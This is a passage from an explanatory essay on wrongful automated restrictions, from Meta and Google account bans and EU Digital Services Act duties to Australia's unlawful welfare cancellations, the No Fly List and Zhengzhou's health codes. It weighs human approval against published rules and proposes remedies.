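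Three days after the suspension, the Oversight Board said that No Kings should have been in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives selected accounts extra review before the company acts against them. The Board said inclusion would probably have prevented the error, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026). Cross-check resembles prior approval, but it protects only the accounts that Meta chooses to include.

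### Google's false positive

Six weeks later, Google made a similar mistake. On 28 November the software developer Noah Dunnagan posted that Google had banned what he described as a secondary account. He lost access to Gmail, Google Photos and Antigravity, Google's AI coding app. In its notice, Google said that the account "might have been created by a computer program or a bot", according to TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*.

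In *A Google account ban just went viral*, Sharma (2026) describes a banned user whose account Google restored within a day. By then, millions of people had seen his post and a Google DeepMind employee had publicly promised a fix. Sharma notes that most people in the same position have only the appeal form.

NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?* reproduces Google's 30 November statement. The company called the suspension a mistake by automated systems that look for signs of hijacking or abuse, and said that Dunnagan's use of Antigravity or Gemini, Google's AI model, had nothing to do with it. Google did not identify the signs. ETV Bharat's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026) reports Dunnagan's guess that the account had been inactive for some time, and that activating a gift linked to a trial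 then looked like fraud.

Google promised to reduce false positives and improve the process for correcting them. From 1 December, it would let more people unlock their accounts through text-message verification, and those who could not would be able to appeal. It also said it does not delete emails, photos or files while an account is temporarily locked. Text-message verification suits a suspected hijacking, because software can check in seconds whether the user has the right phone. It would not help someone accused of breaking a rule, because having the right phone does not show whether they broke it.

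An appeal also has to work for someone who cannot log in. agwa.name's *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (2025) describes the 2024 suspension of SSLMate's Google Cloud account. Google required the company's owner to send an email from the address on the disabled account, but its system rejected the message because the account was disabled. Support staff then asked for project numbers that the owner could look up only by logging in. Google eventually restored access but never explained the suspension.

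### What European law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers many account bans in the European Union. Unlike the rule for platform workers' accounts, it does not require a person to decide on a ban before it takes effect. Article 14 requires companies to publish their restrictions in clear language, along with the procedures and tools they use to moderate content, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. Meta's conflicting strike limits are hard to reconcile with this duty, although the Act does not expressly require companies to publish a strike limit.

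Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a company that suspends or closes an account to give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must disclose whether the company used automated means to make the decision, but the user has no right to the name of anyone who approved the ban.

Article 20 gives users a right to complain to the platform. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not decide them solely by automated means, according to Prighter's copy of the Act. The word "supervision" is open to interpretation, because an employee could supervise thousands of automated rejections without opening a file. Platforms must also tell complainants that they can take the dispute to an outside body. If software alone rejected Camille Hanson's appeal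 from Portugal, Meta appears to have broken the rule on automation. Its statement that she could not request another review was misleading at best.

The Act's duties to give reasons and hear complaints might not have covered either of the autumn suspensions, even if both users had been in Europe. Those duties, in Articles 17 and 20, apply when a platform objects to information that the user provided, such as a post. Meta suspended No Kings after a burst of reading, and Google locked Dunnagan's account because of apparent signs of hijacking or abuse. Neither company had objected to anything the user had published. The GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions could still help if losing the account affected the user seriously enough.

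### What the figures leave out

Users contested 165 million moderation decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, about 30 per cent, according to European Commission figures in Pingen (2026), *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. The totals combine account bans with removed posts and reduced visibility, and do not separate automated decisions from human ones. The share of mistakes among all decisions could be much lower than 30 per cent, because users with a good case are more likely to appeal. A rejected appeal is also weak evidence that the original decision was correct if the same software made both decisions.

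Platforms published their first transparency reports in a common format in early 2026. Earlier reports used different categories and file formats, as CADE's *First harmonised DSA transparency reports standardise platform content moderation data* explains. Researchers can now more easily compare how much each platform restricts, but they cannot tell from the counts how many restrictions were justified.

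Companies' own claims are often hard to interpret because they leave out the starting figure. In November 2025 Google said that it had reduced incorrect suspensions of advertisers by more than 80 per cent and was resolving 99 per cent of their appeals within 24 hours, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Advertiser Suspension Improvements* (2025). That reduction could be from 1,000 wrongful suspensions to under 200, or from a million to under 200,000. The appeals figure also doesn't show how many advertisers were reinstated, since a rejected appeal can count as resolved.

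Outside reviewers could provide better evidence if they saw the cases. Under the Act, users in the Union can ask one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, to review decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it had received more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions by March 2026, of which more than 5,000 fell within its scope. It decided fewer than 150 after seeing the relevant content, and overturned about 35 per cent of those suspensions.

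In the vast majority of the other cases, platforms did not supply the content. When that happens, the Centre rules for the user by default, so these decisions are not evidence that the platform was wrong. Platforms do not have to carry out the Centre's decisions.

Some platforms may have had nothing useful to send the Centre, which asks for the last piece of content that broke the rules. Most of the eligible disputes concerned alleged breaches of account policies, and a ban for suspicious behaviour might not rest on any particular post. The Centre cannot easily review such a ban. It also does not accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, two of the problems that users raised with the Oversight Board.

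### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The rule applies to the whole age group, regardless of what an account holder has posted, and parents cannot consent to an exception. A platform that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and their parents face no penalty.

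In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The figure does not show how many of those accounts belonged to people over 16, or how many younger children still had accounts.

The age criterion is clear to users, who know their own age, but platforms have difficulty measuring it. They can estimate age from a face or from how someone uses an account, but a government-commissioned trial found these estimates less reliable for people close to the limit. A 17-year-old whom the software mistakes for 15 can correct the false positive with proof of age. The law offers no waiver for a correctly identified 15-year-old who depends on an account to keep in touch with distant relatives.

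Human approval would add little to the first check, because an employee looking at a photograph cannot reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old either. Large platforms could afford the staff, since reviewing all 4.7 million accounts at two minutes each would take about 157,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 80 people. Employees would be more useful in appeals, where users can give them documents that the software has not seen.

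### Bans by AI developers

AI developers also ban users under published usage policies. Anthropic goes further than most and publishes how many accounts it has banned, how many appeals it has received and how many succeeded. As with the European figures, the number of successful appeals doesn't include people who were wrongly banned and never appealed.

A ban matters more when the developer also runs other services. Google said in its November statement that it normally responded to prohibited use of Gemini or Antigravity by warning the user and then disabling only that service. Google engineer Varun Mohan later announced that the company had revised Antigravity's terms so that a violation leads to suspension from Antigravity alone, according to TechRadar's *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’*. Even if Google already followed that practice, the revision helps users because they can now cite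 a published term.

Some developers vet people before letting them use particular models or functions. OpenAI, for example, asks organisations to verify their identity before using some of its models, and Antigravity had asked Dunnagan for an identity check. Refusing someone a single function is milder than closing their account, and a developer can ask for evidence before any harm occurs. But people without the right documents may fail the check even if they would have followed every rule.

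### Which bans a person could approve first

The number of cases does not rule out human review of complaints. If a person spent two minutes on each of the 165 million decisions that users contested in Europe, the work would take 5.5 million hours, which is about 1,400 full-time staff over two years across all platforms. At fifteen minutes each, it would take about 10,400 staff. Requiring human approval before each decision would also cover the decisions that nobody contests, including the closure of fake accounts that programs create in bulk, so reviewers would spend much of their time on accounts that no one misses.

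Exempting suspected bots from human approval would save a lot of work, but it would have left out No Kings and Dunnagan, because software took both for bots. It would be safer to base the requirement on what the owner stands to lose. A platform could require approval to ban accounts that are more than a year old or that earn money, and let software ban new ones, subject to appeal.

A platform can block an established account immediately and decide later whether to ban it permanently. If Instagram had used temporary suspensions, Meta could have blocked the account as soon as it detected the first bullseye, and an employee could have decided before the block lapsed whether to make it permanent. Someone or something would still have had to detect the threat, which did not happen promptly in that case.

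Before approving a ban for accumulated strikes, an employee would need to review the posts behind them and the user's replies, not just count the strikes, because software may have issued every one. If a platform permanently banned 100,000 established accounts a year and each review took half an hour, it would need about 25 full-time reviewers. The number of bans here is hypothetical, but the breakdown that the Oversight Board wants platforms to publish would help outsiders find the real one.

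## Who answers for a wrong restriction

A reviewer can spend half an hour on a ban and still get it wrong, and the people who wrote the rule she applies can also make mistakes. A wrongly banned user needs someone who can explain the decision and someone who can reverse it, and these may be different people. If the rule caused the mistake, someone also has to change it before it leads to more wrongful bans.

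The table compares the three arrangements at their best, when approvers read the files, companies publish their criteria and programs apply them correctly.

| | A named person approves each restriction | Software applies published criteria | Software may grant, but only a person may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom can the user ask? | The approver | The organisation that adopted the rule | The person who refused, and the organisation that set the screening rules |
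| What can they explain? | Why this case justified a restriction | What the rule requires, why it exists and which facts met it | The reasons for refusal, but perhaps not why the software picked out the case |
| Who can undo this restriction? | The approver or her superior | Whoever handles complaints, if they may make exceptions | The person who refused, her superior or an appeal body |
| Who can change the rule? | Rarely the approver | The rule's authors | The authors of the screening rules |
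| What can a court review? | Whether the approver had authority and considered the case properly | Whether the rule is lawful and the program followed it | The refusal and the screening rules, if records of both survive |

The first three questions have better answers under named approval. The seller whose warehouse burned down can tell an approver about the fire, and the approver can lift the suspension. But the approver probably cannot change the delivery limit, so the next seller whose warehouse burns down has to persuade someone again. The people who set the limit could add an exception for fires, but they may never hear that one is needed.

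The mixed arrangement divides responsibility for explaining a restriction between two groups. An officer can explain why she refused a traveller without knowing why the software sent her that file, and the people who wrote the risk profile may never see the refusal. A court could examine both the software's selection and the officer's decision, but only if the authority recorded how the traveller matched the profile as well as the officer's reasons.

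### Whether a signature fixes responsibility

Supporters of named approval say a signature stops people from blaming the system. An approver who ignored the courier's receipts in the file has no good answer when asked why she signed.

However, the person nearest to a failure may take the blame for a system she barely controlled. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the driver, because the human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

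One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the operators were misled because they had to infer it from the level in another tank. The plant's managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

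Elish found a similar pattern after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The driver may have been watching a video, so she bore some of the blame. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

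An employee might suspend 400 couriers from a list of scores. Her managers chose the threshold, the deadline and a screen that showed her only the scores. If the suspensions turn out to be wrong, the company can produce her signature, which may satisfy the public but is weak evidence that she was at fault.

Elish does not claim that this happens with every automated system, and she writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. A software error misled the technicians into thinking the machine had not delivered a dose. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer.

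Wrong restrictions often come to light slowly, which gives investigators time to look beyond the approver. They still need a record of what she could see and whether she could refuse. With that record, her signature can help investigators judge whether she was at fault.

### Whether rules make their authors answerable

Under a published rule, blame should fall on someone with more power than an approver. The person who wrote the marketplace's rule chose its limit, and a single question about that limit covers every seller it affects. That person can also correct the limit for all of those sellers at once, which no approver can do.

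But a rule seldom has a single author. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the "problem of many hands" in 1996, one of four barriers to accountability for computer systems that Elish takes up. At the marketplace, a fraud team might propose the limit and lawyers might reword it. A manager might then decide whether a lost parcel counts as undelivered, a programmer might write the code, and a courier company might supply the data. When the program suspends the wrong seller, each of them may honestly believe the mistake was someone else's.

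### Australia's unlawful cancellations

Australia's welfare system is a well-documented example of this problem. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, unemployed people must attend appointments and apply for jobs to receive income support. They get demerits for failing to do so without a valid reason, and repeated failures lead to financial penalties. The third penalty cancels their payment and costs them four weeks' income. This restricts a payment rather than an account, but the decision has the same structure.

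Before April 2022, the law required the authorities to reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed to meet these obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official had to consider whether cancellation was the right response even when there was no excuse. For example, someone who missed a morning appointment but attended that afternoon might deserve to keep her payment.

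According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), nobody changed the process. An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official found none, they recorded the failure and the computer immediately cancelled the payment. A human took part in every case, but neither the official nor the program addressed the question that Parliament had added.

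The error led to 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) records that First Nations people made up 46 per cent of the people affected, compared with an average of 16 per cent of those using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

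Many people had a chance to prevent this. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which was responsible for the policy, told the Ombudsman that its policy team thought the legal team understood how the process worked, including the automation. The legal team thought the policy team understood what the amendment meant. The department intended the new wording to support existing practice, so it planned no changes to that practice.

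Services Australia came close to finding the problem a year before the law took effect. Its staff asked DEWR about the removal of "must" and said a meeting on this and other points was "critically important". The two agencies met four days later. DEWR repeated that the bill was not meant to change any process, and Services Australia raised no further concerns in the records the Ombudsman saw. Later quality checks were unlikely to find the error because staff at both agencies assumed the automated cancellations were lawful.

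Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July without announcing this publicly, and briefed the Ombudsman in late November. The Ombudsman concluded that the department had passed the risk to job seekers.

In law, the computer's decisions counted as those of the department's Secretary, its most senior official. The Secretary answered for them in a statement to a Senate committee in February 2025 and in DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025), which accepted every recommendation. A later Secretary, Simon Duggan, told senators that the system needed an extended period of repair, according to the Shepparton News. The officials who recorded the failures did not become a moral crumple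 zone. The Ombudsman instead blamed the agencies and described what their teams had done. Someone therefore answered for the system, even though no one person's mistake explained its failures.

As in Colorado, publishing the law did not make the program follow it. A job seeker who compared her cancellation letter with the Act might have noticed the word "may", but she could not have known that the official had never considered it. The Ombudsman's second report found that Services Australia did not adequately explain penalty decisions in writing.

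### The American No Fly List

The No Fly List seems to combine the strengths of both arrangements. An agency such as the FBI nominates a person, and the Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI runs, decides whether the person meets a general standard, which is reasonable suspicion that he or she poses one of several kinds of terrorist threat. Airlines are then barred from letting that person board flights to, from or within the United States.

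A careful standard helps little if nobody checks how officials apply it, as the case of Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, shows. In 2004 an FBI agent filling in a form about her was supposed to mark the lists she should be kept off. He did the reverse, which put her on the No Fly List, and police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. The agent learned of his error in 2013 from her lawsuit, and a federal court established these facts in 2014. He had misread the form, which was easy to do, but the mistake could have been exposed years earlier if officials had explained the decision to Ibrahim at the outset.

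Other travellers could not find out whether they were on the list. If an airline turned them away, they could complain to the Department of Homeland Security, but its reply would neither confirm nor deny that they were listed. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), thirteen citizens and permanent residents challenged this practice. Judge Anna Brown held that it violated their right to due process, because the government gave them no reasons and no meaningful chance to respond.

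The government revised the procedure in 2015. A citizen or permanent resident whom an airline has refused to board can now learn whether he is on the list, ask for an unclassified summary of the reasons, and respond to it. The head of the Transportation Security Administration, the agency responsible for airport security, then makes the final decision in a signed order. But the government may withhold some or all of the reasons on national security grounds.

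In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court accepted the new procedure as applied to the four travellers still pursuing the case. The government had not given them all its reasons or evidence, but the court found that they had received enough, given the security interests at stake. A traveller can challenge the final order itself in an appeals court, where the judges may see classified material that he cannot.

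The signed order shows the traveller which official can lift the restriction, which is an improvement on a letter that confirmed nothing, but it helps him much less to contest the decision. Suppose officials suspect him because they believe he once shared a flat with someone who later joined an armed group. If they tell him only that he may be a threat to aviation, he does not know which fact to dispute, so he cannot show that his flatmate was a different person with the same name.

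Even when the government removes someone from the No Fly List, it may not explain why. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that while he was in Sudan, FBI agents told him he was on the list and offered to help remove him if he became an informant on members of his mosque in Oregon. He refused and later sued. The government took him off the list in 2016 and argued that this ended the case. It later promised not to relist him based on the information it had at the time.

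In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Fikre's lawsuit over his placement on the No Fly List could continue even though the government had removed him from it. The government's promise did not rule out listing him again if he did the same things in future, such as attending a particular mosque. The Court did not decide whether his account was true or whether the listing had been lawful. Under the ruling, an agency cannot end such a lawsuit merely by lifting the restriction and promising little about the future.

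### Red health codes in Zhengzhou

In the Chinese city of Zhengzhou, officials deliberately used an automated system to impose restrictions that its rules did not justify. During the pandemic, each resident's phone displayed a health code. A green code allowed travel and entry to public places, while a red code meant a risk of infection and could lead to quarantine.

In the spring of 2022, several small rural banks in Henan province froze withdrawals, and depositors planned to travel to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. In June, many found that their health codes had turned red. The city's Communist Party disciplinary body investigated and counted 1,317 affected depositors. Of these, 446 had scanned a QR code in Zhengzhou. The other 871 had not entered the city but had scanned a Zhengzhou QR code that someone sent them.

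The investigators announced on 22 June that Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, two officials in the city's pandemic control headquarters, had ordered the red codes without authorisation. Feng lost his posts and Zhang was demoted. Three other people received lesser penalties, including a manager at the company that handled the data.

Requiring human approval would not have prevented this abuse, since people gave the order. The abuse was easy to recognise because the health codes had a publicly stated purpose. Holding a bank deposit has nothing to do with infection, and people who had stayed hundreds of kilometres away could not have caught the virus in Zhengzhou. If the authorities had called the codes a general security measure, depositors would have found it harder to show that officials were misusing them.

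The case also supports holding named people responsible. A person made a choice that the rules did not allow, and the disciplinary body could identify and punish him. But the public had to take that body's word that nobody more senior was involved, because the party was investigating its own officials and no independent court tested the findings. If someone higher up approved the plan, punishing the five people may also have protected that person from blame.

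### Remedies that work under either arrangement

A person who faces a restriction needs reasons, whether a human or a program made the decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that Services Australia explain in plain language why it did not accept a particular job seeker's excuse. Requiring the letter to also explain why cancellation was the right response would have exposed the Australian error, because no one could have written that explanation.

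Some reasons for a restriction must stay secret, as the No Fly List shows, but the person affected can still have some way to challenge it. In some British security cases, a lawyer with security clearance sees the secret evidence and argues for that person. This helps less than full disclosure because the lawyer usually cannot discuss the evidence with the person, who may be the only one able to explain why a suspicious-looking contact was innocent.

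Delaying a restriction until someone has reviewed it protects wrongly flagged people from losing income while they wait, but correctly flagged people may cause harm in the meantime. Suppose a platform flags 1,000 couriers, 200 of them wrongly, and each review takes ten days. If a courier earns $100 a day, restricting every account immediately costs the 200 wrongly flagged couriers $200,000 in total. Leaving every account open costs customers the same amount if each of the other 800 couriers causes them $250 of harm during the review.

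If the expected harm is lower than that, the platform should normally leave the accounts open. It could also reduce the harm by holding disputed payments or, for an allegation of violence, by using an emergency block that lapses unless it is promptly reviewed. Australia's Ombudsman proposed a modest version of this protection for job seekers facing the most serious penalties. The agencies would ideally give people five days to get back in touch or explain the failure, instead of suspending their payments automatically.

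An organisation that wrongly restricts someone should restore what they lost without making them prove everything again. By 1 December 2025, Services Australia and DEWR had repaid A$872,963.80 to 604 people, an average of about A$1,445, which is close to four weeks of the lowest unemployment payment in 2025. The average suggests that many people recovered little beyond the missing benefit, though losing it could also have left someone with unpaid rent or a debt.

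The Ombudsman found this approach unfair because people had to find old records to claim further losses, even though the agencies had made the mistake. He recommended that the department help them provide this information before deciding on compensation, and that it consider non-financial harm. With a standard minimum payment for each week of a wrongful restriction, people would not have to prove the basic loss, and those with larger losses could still claim more.

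Compensation also gives an organisation a reason to review restrictions quickly. In the example of the 1,000 couriers, a platform that had to repay lost earnings would owe $200,000 if reviews took ten days and $40,000 if they took two. It would then have to weigh the cost of more reviewers against losses that couriers currently bear.

Published reversal rates can show where errors come from if the organisation breaks them down by rule and by approver. If six employees apply the same rule to similar cases and reviewers overturn 30 per cent of each one's suspensions, the likely cause is the rule, the program or the information on their screens. If five employees have rates near 5 per cent and the sixth has a rate of 30 per cent, her work deserves attention first. The breakdown would make it harder to blame an approver for a fault that appears in everyone's decisions.

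The organisation should publish the number of restrictions and appeals beside each rate, along with the results of random audits, and act on the figures. In Australia, private companies contracted to help job seekers also make some of the early decisions about missed obligations. The Ombudsman found that a high share of these decisions were overturned on review, but the department did not appear to take this into account in its action against the companies.

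Finally, each rule needs a named owner who must keep the program consistent with it and is senior enough to switch the program off. Without that power, the owner will become another person who takes the blame for the system. Naming an owner would ensure that someone had to ask the question that Australia's policy and legal teams left to each other, without making one person guilty of everything that many people did.

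Naming a responsible official may achieve little without a deadline. The 2022 amendments also required the Secretary of DEWR to set out a framework of protections for people who used digital employment services, covering matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias. Parliament set no deadline, and the department drafted a framework but then postponed it to wait for wider government work that followed Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded payment of welfare debts. More than three years after Parliament imposed the duty, the Ombudsman found that the framework still did not exist.

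Responsibility for restarting the cancellations is clearer. In DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, published in August 2026, the Secretary promised to resume each paused power only once personally satisfied that decisions and computer systems would follow the law. DEWR says two powers resumed on 26 October. One allows cancellation when someone does not get back in touch within four weeks, and the other allows suspension when someone refuses work. The rest, including the power behind the 985 unlawful decisions, remain paused, and DEWR expects to restore them in early 2027.

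The government has also set aside A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers who can consider individual circumstances (The Point, *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report*, 2026). Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the department was changing its computer systems and improving guidance and training.

Advocacy groups that advise the department jointly objected that DEWR had not shown how its new processes would prevent unlawful decisions (Antipoverty Centre, 2026, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*). The Antipoverty Centre says the department cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the rules that have now returned, so even a small error rate could affect many people. DEWR could answer part of the objection by publishing the tests that satisfied the Secretary,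 including cases where an official found no reasonable excuse but still decided not to cancel the payment.
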